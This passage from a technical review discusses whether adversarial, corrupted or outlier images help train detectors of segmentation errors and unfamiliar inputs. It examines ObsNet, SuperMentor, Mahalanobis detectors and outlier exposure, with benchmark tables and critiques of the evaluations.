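| None | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| All pixels | 53.2 | 51.9 |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1 | 54.2 |
| All pixels of one class | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| Square | 47.4 | 45.5 |
| Random shape | 44.6 | 44.6 |

Attacking the whole image yields at most 2.3 of the 9.6 points. Attacking scattered pixels doesn't help, and with one objective it makes the observer 6.9 points worse than no attack. Attacking any compact region recovers most of the benefit. The rule for computing the change is the same in every row, so the mask must cause the differences.

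A likely reason is that a whole-image attack can make the main model mislabel nearly every pixel. The observer could then reduce its loss by recognising attacked images, without learning to locate the errors within them. A local attack leaves correctly and incorrectly labelled pixels side by side in the same photograph. Attacking scattered pixels creates a different problem. Altering one pixel can change the main model's labels over a large area around it, so the errors no longer coincide with the altered pixels.

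The one-class row also suggests that the observer isn't mainly learning to find the outline of the attacked region. When the attack covers a single class, such as all the road, the region ends where the road ends, so the attack adds no new outline to the scene. It still does almost as well as attacking a random shape.

The small differences among compact regions are less reliable. Besnier and colleagues compared the regions and chose ε on the same animal images they used for the main result, so 44.6% is probably slightly optimistic. A gap of one or two points between a square and a random shape could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

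They believe the location and shape of the attacked region matter most. The results support the claim about location, but they are weaker evidence on whether the change inside the region has to be adversarial, because every variant uses the gradient. A fair control would be a disturbance stronger than random noise but made without gradients, such as a patch cut from another photograph, adjusted to cause as many errors as the attack. Random noise of the same size as the attack, inside the same shape, would be a less fair control because, as the example with 10,000 pixel values suggests, it would barely affect the main model's labels. Nearly every noisy pixel would count as correct, and the observer would learn to ignore noise.

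With random shapes, the two objectives gave identical FPR95, even though they push the pixels in different directions. The exact direction therefore seems to matter little as long as the main model ends up wrong. If so, the gradient is a convenient way to cause errors at chosen places, and another method might work as well.

### Just beyond the class boundaries

Besnier and colleagues' more specific explanation is that attacks focus training "just beyond the boundaries of the predicted classes", in regions that tend to be far from the training data, "like OOD objects would be".

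This explanation fails in the one-dimensional example with two overlapping classes, where the boundary is at 0 and the troublesome new object is at 10. An attack with ε = 1 moves a B input from 0.5 to −0.5, where the main model answers A. This error is close to the boundary, among familiar inputs where the error predictor already gives high scores, so it doesn't affect the output at 10.

An image has many more directions, and familiar images don't vary along most of them. Suppose a second coordinate, x₂, is 0 in every familiar input, and the main model computes the score x₁ + 5x₂ and answers B when it is positive. Training did not constrain the weight of 5, because x₂ never varied. An attack with ε = 0.3 moves a B input from (1.5, 0) to (1.2, −0.3), where the score is −0.3 and the answer is wrong. Attacks on A inputs similarly push x₂ to +0.3. From such examples, the observer can learn to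 flag inputs whose x₂ is far from 0.

It would then probably catch an unknown object at (2, 1), which the main model confidently labels B with a score of 7. It would still miss one at (10, 0). Attacks can thus train an observer on directions that familiar data don't use and to which the main model is sensitive. They don't help it detect an unknown object that looks like an extreme example of a known class.

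Experiments must determine whether real objects tend to lie in the directions that attacks explore. The ablations only partly support the boundary explanation. Attacks on whole images and on scattered pixels are also designed to push pixels across class boundaries, but they help little or do harm, so crossing a boundary is not enough to make an attack useful.

The attacked images may not need to stay close to the training data. Besnier and colleagues tried values of ε, the step size, up to about 1 on the CamVid animals. The best was 0.02, but they report that the observer still performed reasonably well with large values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step near 1 turns the attacked region into garish noise, far from the training data. The tolerance for large steps fits the simpler idea that the observer benefits from any local disturbance that fools the main model.

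Training on attacks also teaches the observer to detect attacks. When Besnier and colleagues attacked a random square in each ordinary CamVid test image, ObsNet's FPR95 was 42.1%, compared with 52.8% for Monte Carlo dropout and 58.4% for ConfidNet. The test used the same one-step method as the training, so it doesn't show how well ObsNet would detect attacks from someone who also knew about the observer.

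### Ordinary errors in the scores

All these comparisons count errors on unknown objects together with ordinary errors. The observer's training target does not distinguish the two either, and Besnier and colleagues note that the observer also gives low confidence to familiar regions where errors are likely, such as class edges and distant objects. This is correct behaviour for an error predictor, but it means that a good score is not direct evidence that the observer finds unknown objects such as deer.

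The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) shows that the evaluation groups unknown objects with ordinary errors. Precision is the share of selected pixels that belong to the positive class, and AUPR averages it over all thresholds. A detector that guesses has an AUPR equal to the positive class's share of all pixels. On BDD Anomaly, one of the weaker baselines had an AUROC of 53.1%, barely better than guessing, but an AUPR of 88.0%. The positive class must therefore cover most of the image, so it must be the correctly labelled pixels, with unknown objects and ordinary errors together in the negative class.

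The choice of what counts as positive has a large effect on AUPR. In *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues counted only the unknown objects as positive. Plain softmax confidence scored 9.1% on StreetHazards and 7.0% on BDD Anomaly, compared with the 94.7% and 95.4% that Besnier and colleagues reported. The segmentation networks differed, but most of a gap that large must come from the definition of a positive.

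We can partly separate the two abilities by comparing results on CamVid with and without animals. On ordinary CamVid images, ObsNet's FPR95 was 47.7%, 4.8 points better than Monte Carlo dropout's 52.5%. With animals the lead was 4.7 points, so ObsNet's advantage over dropout doesn't seem to come from the animals. Its advantage over softmax, however, grew from 14.2 points to 20.8. Adding animals also improved ObsNet's score by 3.1 points but worsened the scores of softmax and ConfidNet, which suggests that ObsNet gives animal pixels higher error scores than it gives the average ordinary error.

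A year later, the same group tested this more directly in *Instance-Aware Observer Network for Out-of-Distribution Object Segmentation* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2022), treating only the animal pixels as positive. ObsNet's FPR95 was 40.5%, against 70.0% for softmax, and its AUROC was 87.9%, against 76.7%. So ObsNet does detect the animals, and its margin over softmax is wider than in the mixed test. But the comparison didn't include an observer trained without attacks, so we can't tell how much of the margin the attacks contributed.

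ObsNet's AUPR in that test was only 22.7%, about twice that of softmax. It was low because unknown objects occupy few pixels. If an animal covers 1% of an image, and a threshold catches 95% of its pixels but also flags 40.5% of all other pixels, only about one flagged pixel in 43 belongs to the animal. In the 2022 paper's example, a crowd of pedestrians, which is full of edges between classes, gets a higher average score than a scene with one unknown object in the middle of the road.

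Besnier and colleagues responded by adding a third network that outlines objects without naming them. They discard all alarms outside the outlines and average the observer's scores within each one, so that every object gets a single score. How well this works depends heavily on the outlines:

| Pixels kept | FPR95 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40.5 | 22.7 |
| Outlines from a network trained on Cityscapes | 31.3 | 49.4 |
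| Outlines from a network trained on COCO | 8.7 | 70.1 |
| True outlines | 1.0 | 90.5 |

COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, includes labelled examples of seven of the 19 animal species, among them cows, zebras and elephants. The 8.7% result is therefore excellent partly because the network had already learned what many of these "unknown" objects look like. Cityscapes has no animal class, so 31.3% is a better guide to how the system would handle a species it had not been trained to recognize.

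Because each object had one score, Besnier and colleagues could also compare ObsNet to dropout on unknown objects alone. The FPR95 figures below use the true outlines and leave out very small objects.

| Test | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | ObsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid with pasted animals | 43.3 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| StreetHazards | 80.0 | 74.5 | 72.6 |
| BDD Anomaly | 65.6 | 61.9 | 53.3 |

ObsNet's largest lead over dropout is 8.6 points, on the real photographs of BDD Anomaly. With the same kind of segmentation network, its lead on those photographs in the mixed pixel test was 1.2 points. The many ordinary errors in the pixel score may therefore have hidden a real advantage on unknown objects. But the advantage is hard to use in practice because a car doesn't have the true outlines. With the network trained on COCO, ObsNet's AUROC on BDD Anomaly dropped from 86.8% to 64.5%, and dropout's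 from 82.5% to 62.2%.

### On a public benchmark

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark for finding unknown objects in road scenes, is the closest thing to an independent check on ObsNet. Its anomaly track has 100 test images of many kinds of objects. The organisers keep most of the labels secret, so researchers can't tune their detectors to them. Only the unknown objects count as positive.

Besnier and colleagues list the results of 14 methods with their code. A selection, in per cent:

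| Method | Trained on real outliers? | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 28.0 | 72.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | no | 28.9 | 69.5 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| ObsNet | no | 75.4 | 26.7 |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 78.0 | 9.8 |
| Maximized entropy | yes | 85.5 | 15.0 |

Image resynthesis rebuilds the photograph from the main model's labels and looks for places where the result differs from the original. Among the methods that use no real outliers, ObsNet had the highest AUPR by 18.5 points. On a measure that scores whole objects instead of pixels, it beat all 13 others, including those trained on real outliers. Monte Carlo dropout nearly matched ObsNet on the earlier street datasets but was far behind here.

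This is better evidence than the pasted animals that ObsNet works on real photographs. It is weaker evidence that the attacks help, because the list doesn't include an observer trained without them. In *Probing Contextual Diversity*, Galesso and colleagues judged ObsNet's result the best among those comparable with their own, but noted that evaluations of pure OOD detection on other benchmarks were missing.

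That lead was gone by November 2022, when *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) reported an AUPR of 88.9% and an FPR95 of 11.4% without using any negative examples, real or synthetic. Its method stores 100,000 feature vectors from the familiar training images. It scores each part of a new image by its average distance to the three nearest stored vectors, then adds a confidence score from the main model's logits. RbA, which takes its anomaly score from a newer type of segmentation network, had an AUPR of 86.1% and an FPR95 of 15.9%. More recent detectors have done better. Wizwand's *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page, which compiles published results, lists a best AUPR of 96.3% for the anomaly track.

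ObsNet is therefore no longer competitive as a detector of unknown road objects. It's still unclear whether training on attacks is worthwhile, because the main models have changed as well. On a related set of road photographs, the nearest-neighbour method of Galesso and colleagues had an AUPR of 33.6% with features from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. With features from a small vision transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly, it had 79.8%. That difference is larger than the gap between ObsNet and the methods that overtook it. Both networks that Besnier and colleagues observed in 2021, SegNet and DeepLab v3+, were convolutional. A fair test would be to train the same observer on a transformer's features, once with attacks and once without.

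The nearest-neighbour method also mainly measures unfamiliarity, so its lead on this benchmark doesn't mean it detects ordinary mistakes better. On ordinary CamVid images, ObsNet had the lowest FPR95 of the ten methods compared.

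## Do adversarial mistakes teach more than natural or corrupted ones?

Besnier and colleagues didn't test whether images altered without gradients would have trained the observer equally well. Han and Zhang made a more direct comparison by training the same kind of error predictor on one source of mistakes at a time: ordinary images, images with one of four corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter or changed colour saturation), or images altered by one of four attacks. Their main models were a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, and their datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

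### How the comparison works

Han and Zhang call their error predictor a mentor. Unlike ObsNet, it sees only the image, without the main model's feature maps or its answer. It consists of an image network, already trained on ImageNet, with two branches on top. One branch predicts whether the main model will be right. The other predicts the probabilities that the main model will give to each class. The loss is the sum of two parts:

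L = L_r + L_d.

L_r is the usual loss for a right-or-wrong target. L_d is a distillation loss, which rewards the mentor for imitating the main model. If the main model gives class k the probability p_k and the mentor predicts q_k, then L_d equals −Σ_k p_k log q_k, up to a constant. Suppose the main model, given a photograph of a dog, assigns 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "bird". The right-or-wrong target records only that the model made a mistake, while the distillation target also shows that it chose "cat" and gave "dog" 30%.

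The four attacks build on the gradient step described earlier. PGD takes several small steps instead of one. CW searches for the smallest change that fools the model. Jitter adds noise to the model's outputs to produce more varied wrong answers, and PIFGSM alters patches instead of separate pixels. By default, PGD, Jitter and PIFGSM can change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Many attacks this weak fail, and the mentor also trains on the failed ones, labelled "correct", with mistakes making up half of every batch.

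The score on each test set is the average of two accuracies, one on images the main model got right and one on images it got wrong. A mentor that accepts 90% of the right answers and catches 60% of the mistakes scores 75%, and one that always answers "correct" scores 50%. Unlike AUROC, this score depends on the threshold. The overall score is the mean over nine test sets, one for each source of mistakes.

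The figures changed between versions of the paper. The final system, SuperMentor, scores 70.4% on ImageNet in the version Han and Zhang published at ICML, a machine learning conference, but 77.0% in an earlier version. The detailed breakdowns below come from the earlier version, so they are better for comparing methods than for judging absolute performance.

### Which mistakes gave the best mentors?

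This table shows the overall scores for transformer mentors trained to predict the mistakes of the ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Mistakes in the training set | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 149 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary | 151 | 65.7 |
| Saturation | 240 | 65.9 |
| Spatter | 222 | 66.6 |
| Speckle noise | 690 | 67.9 |
| CW attack | 487 | 69.5 |
| PGD attack | 447 | 71.4 |
| Jitter attack | 338 | 71.7 |
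| PIFGSM attack | 1,613 | 78.0 |

Every attack beats every corruption here. On CIFAR-100, PIFGSM is again well ahead, at 73.6%, but speckle noise, a corruption, scores 68.7%, slightly above the other three attacks.

PIFGSM also supplies more than ten times as many mistakes as ordinary images do, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. The gap between PIFGSM and ordinary mistakes is smaller when ordinary mistakes are plentiful. It is 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary mentor trained on 773 mistakes, but 3.7 on ImageNet, where it trained on 5,967. Quantity can't explain everything, though, because the Jitter mentor trained on half as many mistakes as the speckle-noise mentor and still scored 3.8 points higher.

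The imitation branch matters more than the source of the mistakes. Without L_d, the PIFGSM mentor's score on CIFAR-10 falls from 78.0% to 58.2%, below the score of the mentor trained on ordinary mistakes with L_d. Replacing the main model's probabilities with just its chosen class lowers the score by only one point. Imitation plausibly helps because a mentor that can predict the main model's answer only has to judge whether that answer fits the image. Without L_d, the mentor would have to learn both skills from the right-or-wrong labels alone.

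Mixing sources helps slightly. A mentor trained on ordinary, speckled and PIFGSM images together scored 79.1% on CIFAR-10, 1.1 points more than one trained on PIFGSM images alone. Han and Zhang conclude that the sources overlap heavily and recommend training only on attacked images to save computation.

SuperMentor, a transformer mentor trained on PIFGSM images at 1/255, follows that recommendation. In the published version, it scores 70.4% on ImageNet, compared with 66.7% for the best rival method and 65.1% for a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. In the earlier version, SuperMentor scored 77.0% and the best rival, which was softmax, scored 74.7%. Softmax confidence involves no training on mistakes, so its ten-point drop between versions must come from a change in the tests or the threshold.

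### Four of the nine tests are attacks

The overall score favours mentors trained on attacks, because four of the nine test sets contain attacked images.

Training on PIFGSM attacks probably also helped the mentor with ordinary and corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the PIFGSM mentor leads the ordinary mentor by 12.3 points, averaged over nine test sets. If the two were equally good on the five sets without attacks, the PIFGSM mentor would have to lead by 12.3 × 9/4, or about 28 points, on the four attacked sets. It averages 78% on those, so the ordinary mentor would have to score about 50%, no better than guessing, which seems unlikely.

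On ImageNet, the same calculation is much less favourable to attacks. PIFGSM leads by 3.7 points when the main model is the ResNet50 and by 2.2 when it is the transformer. Leads of about 8 and 5 points on the attacked sets would be enough to produce these gaps, even if PIFGSM had no advantage on the other sets.

Even the CIFAR-10 result needs some caution, because the earlier version of the paper split the images into training and test sets separately for each source. The ordinary mentor trained on 9,698 of the 10,000 photographs, and the PIFGSM test set contained attacked copies of 3,226, so at least 2,924 photographs appear in both. A mentor that had memorised the label "correct" for a clean photograph might give the attacked copy the same label, which would push its score on attacks towards 50%. The 70–30 split in the published version avoids this problem if every source uses the same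 images for training.

The table breaks the scores down by type of test image. It includes ConfidNet for comparison because ConfidNet learns without attacked or corrupted images. The third dataset contains microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. For softmax, the table uses the best of the three thresholds that Han and Zhang tried on each main model.

| Main model and data | Test images | SuperMentor | ConfidNet | Softmax |
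|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | ordinary | 78.9 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| | corrupted | 75.0 | 68.3 | 77.3 |
| | attacked | 78.4 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | ordinary | 72.7 | 73.3 | 78.5 |
| | corrupted | 71.6 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| | attacked | 75.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| ResNet50, tissue | ordinary | 88.7 | 83.6 | 74.5 |
| | corrupted | 68.6 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| | attacked | 88.4 | 82.1 | 76.2 |

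SuperMentor has the highest score on attacked images in all three cases, but never on corrupted images. When the main model is the transformer, softmax beats SuperMentor by about six points on both ordinary and corrupted images, so SuperMentor leads overall only because of its score on attacked images. If the three types of image were weighted equally instead of 1:4:4, softmax would lead for that model, 73.6% to 73.2%.

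On corrupted images, SuperMentor does much better than ConfidNet for the first model and somewhat worse for the other two. On blurred tissue images it scores 69.8%, almost 20 points below ConfidNet. The two predictors also differ in size and design, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the training images. But they give little support to the idea that training on adversarial images is generally the best preparation for corrupted ones.

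The table gives softmax an advantage by using its best threshold, which can only be picked after seeing the results. For the transformer, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the overall softmax score from 71.9% to 53.8%. A user would need some held-out mistakes to choose the threshold, while a mentor trained on balanced batches already has a usable one.

### How unfamiliar are the test images?

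The corrupted images, which Han and Zhang call "out-of-domain", all show known classes and use the mildest of the standard corruption levels. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet50 made 298 mistakes on the blurred images and 302 on the originals. Good performance on those blurred images is therefore weak evidence of how a mentor handles unfamiliar inputs.

They also tested SuperMentor on more unusual versions of ImageNet classes. It scored between 67% and 69% on objects pasted onto other backgrounds, and 58.7% on both sketches and artistic renderings such as cartoons and graffiti. They compared these scores only with the 50% expected from guessing, so it isn't clear whether SuperMentor beats softmax on these images.

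The study tests cases like the car in the fog, but none of these tests includes a new class like the deer, so the study doesn't show what a mentor would do with one.

### Why do small perturbations work better?

The size of the perturbation has a large effect on the mentor's score. In the published results for one attack on CIFAR-10, the score falls from 74.3% to 49.7% as the limit on each pixel's change rises from 1/255 to 8/255. In the earlier version, the score also falls with stronger speckle noise, from 67.4% at the weakest of four levels to 49.7% at the strongest, though the two weakest levels gave similar scores.

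The smallest attack tested worked best, so an even smaller one might work better. Shrinking the attack must stop helping at some point, because an attack of size zero leaves the ordinary images unchanged. The mentor trained on ordinary images scored 65.7% in the earlier version, compared with 78.0% for PIFGSM at 1/255.

Han and Zhang attribute these results to how close the images lie to the boundary between the main model's classes. They argue that slightly altered images lie near this boundary, so they teach the mentor where it is. Ordinary images are mostly farther away, and strongly altered ones go too far past it. The argument is reasonable, but its main evidence is the mentors' accuracy, which is what it is meant to explain.

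The results for CW count against it. CW searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input, so its successful attacks should lie especially close to the boundary. Yet among transformer mentors, CW gave the lowest score of the four attacks for both main models on both CIFAR datasets, though sometimes by only about a point. PIFGSM, which doesn't search for the smallest change, gave the highest score or tied for it.

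A simpler explanation is that training on strong attacks failed because all nine test sets use mild corruptions or weak attacks. A mentor trained at 8/255 may learn that heavy noise means a mistake, and so predict no mistakes on test images without heavy noise. It would then score 50%, which is almost exactly what it got. Testing each mentor at every attack strength would check this. If the mentor trained at 8/255 did well on images attacked at 8/255, the problem would be a mismatch between training and testing, and distance from the boundary would be a less convincing explanation.

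This might also explain why ObsNet still worked reasonably well with much larger steps. Its training attacks were local, so it could compare disturbed and undisturbed activity within one scene, even when the attack was crude. A mentor, by contrast, receives only pixels, and the attack covers the whole image.

A mentor trained on the ResNet50's PIFGSM mistakes scored 78.0% at predicting that model's errors on CIFAR-10 and 75.4% at predicting the transformer's. Han and Zhang infer that the two models make similar mistakes. If so, the mentor may largely be learning which images are hard for classifiers in general, rather than the boundary of one model.

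### Attacks as a substitute for new classes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used attacked images to tune a detector of unfamiliar inputs when no real examples of such inputs were available, then tested the detector on new classes.

Their detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. Let f(x) be the features of image x in one layer of the main model, μ_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within classes. The confidence score is

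M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much familiar images usually vary. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, and familiar images of a class have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. An image that differs from the class average by 0.5 on only the first feature has a squared distance of 0.25. An image that differs by 0.5 on only the second has a squared distance of 25, because familiar images almost never vary that much in that direction.

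The class averages and the covariance come from familiar images alone. Negative examples are needed to set the weights the detector uses when it adds up the scores from each layer. Lee and colleagues found these weights by training a logistic regression to separate familiar images from negatives. They also tuned the size of a small change that the detector makes to each image before scoring it. In the favourable version, the negatives were 1,000 images from the unfamiliar dataset later used for testing. In the more realistic version, the negatives were familiar images altered with the fast gradient sign method.

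The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images caught using a 34-layer ResNet while accepting 95% of familiar ones. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Tuned on the unfamiliar data | Tuned on attacks | Softmax, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 96.4 | 75.8 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1 | 95.5 | 44.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 | 45.4 |
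| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 91.9 | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 | 18.8 |

When tuned on attacks, the CIFAR-100 detector loses between 21 and 50 points, although Lee and colleagues say that this tuning maintains the detector's performance. Their claim is nearly true for two of the CIFAR-10 rows. The loss also depends on the main model. With DenseNet, another convolutional network, the CIFAR-100 detector loses nothing on TinyImageNet or LSUN but 20 points on house numbers. The detector tuned on attacks still beats plain softmax in every row, so attacks are a usable substitute when nothing better is available.

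Detection may suffer most on house numbers because they are detectable in different layers from the other images. Lee and colleagues found that, in tests with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, early layers often detected TinyImageNet, LSUN and attacked images better than the last layer did. They don't list house numbers among these examples. If attacks mainly disturb the early layers, tuning on attacked images would give those layers more weight, which would help detect some unfamiliar images more than others.

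Tuning a detector on attacks instead of real unfamiliar images can make it worse than not tuning it. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN, the older method that alters each image at run time, caught 62.7% of house numbers when tuned on real examples of them, but only 12.2% when tuned on attacks. Plain softmax caught 20.3%.

Tuning a detector on one adversarial attack doesn't always prepare it for another. For a ResNet trained on house numbers, the Mahalanobis detector recognised images altered by the DeepFool attack with an AUROC of 95.7% when tuned on DeepFool images, but 72.2% when tuned on images altered by the fast gradient sign method.

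## Why does training on one kind of outlier often fail on another?

Training on real photographs from another dataset can fail in the same way as training on attacks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained classifiers to be unsure about images from one outside dataset, then tested them on several others. They used a confidence loss:

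L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + β · E_out[KL(U ‖ p(x))].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on familiar images, where p_y is the probability of the true class. The second term is an average over the outliers, weighted by β. It penalises the classifier for departing from uniform probabilities:

KL(U ‖ p) = (1/K) Σ_k log(1/(K p_k)).

With ten classes, the penalty is zero when every class gets 10%, and 1.85 when one class gets 91% and the others 1% each.

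The table shows how well the maximum softmax probability then separated familiar images from outliers. The figures are AUROC percentages for VGGNet, a convolutional network.

| Familiar data | Outliers in the test | Seen in training? | Ordinary loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | yes | 62.6 | 99.9 |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | no | 64.6 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | LSUN scenes | no | 61.8 | 100.0 |
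| House numbers | random noise | no | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | yes | 46.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | no | 39.6 | 31.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | no | 40.7 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | no | 10.2 | 14.1 |

The house-number classifier became almost perfect on every kind of outlier, including three it had never seen. The CIFAR-10 classifier became almost perfect on house numbers but got worse on both sets of unseen photographs.

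Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers don't cover the other test sets. The two classifiers probably learned different rules. A digit classifier can learn what a digit looks like and assign low confidence to everything else, including scenes and noise. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers can reach a low loss by assigning low confidence only to digits, which doesn't help with other unfamiliar images, such as a teapot. The number of classes can't explain the difference, because both datasets have ten.

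The coverage problem recurs here because the penalty constrains the classifier's output where the training outliers lie, and the teapot is neither there nor among the familiar images. Suppose familiar inputs cluster around 0 and training outliers around 5. A detector with a single cutoff would put it near 2.5 and accept every unknown object at −8 as familiar. If half of all inputs were such objects, the detector would be wrong half the time. *RODEO* (2025) derives the same 50% error in a simple model where the test outliers lie far from the training outliers.

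### Are the baselines really worse than guessing?

An AUROC of 39.6% would mean that the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier tended to be more confident about TinyImageNet than about its own test images. This is doubtful because, with the best threshold, the same scores separated an equal mix of the two with 62.6% accuracy.

A possible explanation is that the network gave many images of both kinds a top probability that the computer rounded to exactly 1, and the AUROC calculation gave no credit for ties. ODIN's results fit this explanation, because ODIN softens the probabilities before comparing them. The classifier that had scored 31.8% on TinyImageNet scored 70.6% with ODIN.

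The decline after training on house numbers is more certain than the baseline figure, because other measurements also fell. The share of TinyImageNet images caught while accepting 95% of familiar ones fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. With AlexNet, another convolutional network, AUROC fell from 59.2% to 52.1% without ODIN and from 69.1% to 65.6% with it.

Lee and colleagues also tried giving the CIFAR-10 classifier an eleventh class for outliers, but it generalised even less well. With ODIN, this classifier detected TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 47.3%, compared with 70.6% for the confidence loss. They attribute this to overfitting to the house numbers.

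### Outlier exposure

Labelled anomalies are usually too few to represent every kind of anomaly. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) give this as the reason most methods learn only from normal data. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) instead used very large and varied collections of outliers.

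Their loss was nearly the same as the confidence loss. On outliers, it used the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which equals the KL penalty plus the constant log K, so both have the same gradients. The important change was in the choice of outliers. For house numbers and the two CIFAR datasets, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with all CIFAR images removed. For TinyImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs, they came from about 22,000 ImageNet classes.

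Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned existing classifiers for a few passes and tested them on outliers from other sources. In the next table, FPR95 is the percentage of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers, averaged over the test sets.

| Familiar data | Softmax | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 |
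| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 |

Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 contain artificial noise or blobs, which are easy to detect after this training. On the five sets of real images, the average still improved greatly, from 40.3% to 14.9%.

The benefit can extend to outliers unlike any in training. Training the house-number classifier using natural images as outliers cut its FPR95 on icons and emojis from 11.4% to 0.3%. The method also worked on text, where training a classifier of newsgroup posts using Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut its false positive rate at 90% detection from 42.4% to 4.9%.

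Training on outliers helped little when the new classes closely resembled the familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, compared with 95% for guessing. When the Places365 classifier had to detect 69 new scene categories, FPR95 rose slightly, from 87.3% to 87.5%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied outlier exposure to PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, it generally rated images of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC for detecting them was 15.8%. The method raised this to 75.8%.

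### Adding outliers to a confidence branch

Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor designed a confidence branch, an extra output b(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the classifier's confidence, and trained it only on familiar data. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with an added loss term, 0.5 · E_out[log b(x)], which pushes the estimate towards zero on outliers. This is much like setting ConfidNet's target to zero for a substitute deer.

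The table gives FPR95, in per cent, averaged over the test outliers.

| Familiar data | Softmax | Branch, familiar data only | Branch, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 38.7 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.6 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.3 | 66.9 | 20.1 |

On TinyImageNet, the branch trained only on familiar data was worse than softmax, but adding outliers to its training reduced its FPR95 by 46.8 points. The branch's design stayed the same, so it had probably done poorly because it was trained without outliers. The test didn't include the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the branch could still detect those.

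### Which outliers help?

Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images distorted with noise as training outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise's statistical pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. A low training loss on outliers therefore doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything useful about unfamiliar images.

Using more varied outliers helped much more. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUPR of 78.5%, compared with 59.2% for softmax without outliers. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely improved it. But each added class may also have brought more images, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

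Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, tested the number of outlier images and the number of outlier classes separately. They first cut the images to a tenth while keeping all 1,000 classes, which made little difference. When they then cut the classes from 1,000 to 100 without reducing the number of images further, detection became significantly worse with every method they tried. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly found that 50,000 of the 80 million web images worked almost as well as the full set.

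How varied the training outliers need to be seems to depend on the familiar data. Using ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier considerably, but using the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. This resembles the asymmetry with house numbers, where training outliers failed when they were less varied than the familiar images.

The outliers also shouldn't be recognisable by an irrelevant feature such as formatting, because a network may learn to recognise that feature instead of unfamiliar content. In their text experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar text.

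### Tuning on the test outliers

A detector's settings can also overfit to one kind of outlier. For each outlier dataset, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose among 126 combinations of 21 β values, two batch sizes and three learning rates.

Suppose a detector has two settings. Setting A catches 90% of house numbers and 40% of scenes, while setting B catches 40% of house numbers and 90% of scenes. A researcher who tunes the detector separately for each test would report 90% on both. But a detector in use needs a single setting, and either one catches only 65% of an equal mix. If the unfamiliar inputs are of a third kind, neither figure is much help in predicting performance.

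The effect can be large on real data. The Mahalanobis detector caught far more images of house numbers when it was tuned on such images than when it was tuned on adversarial attacks.

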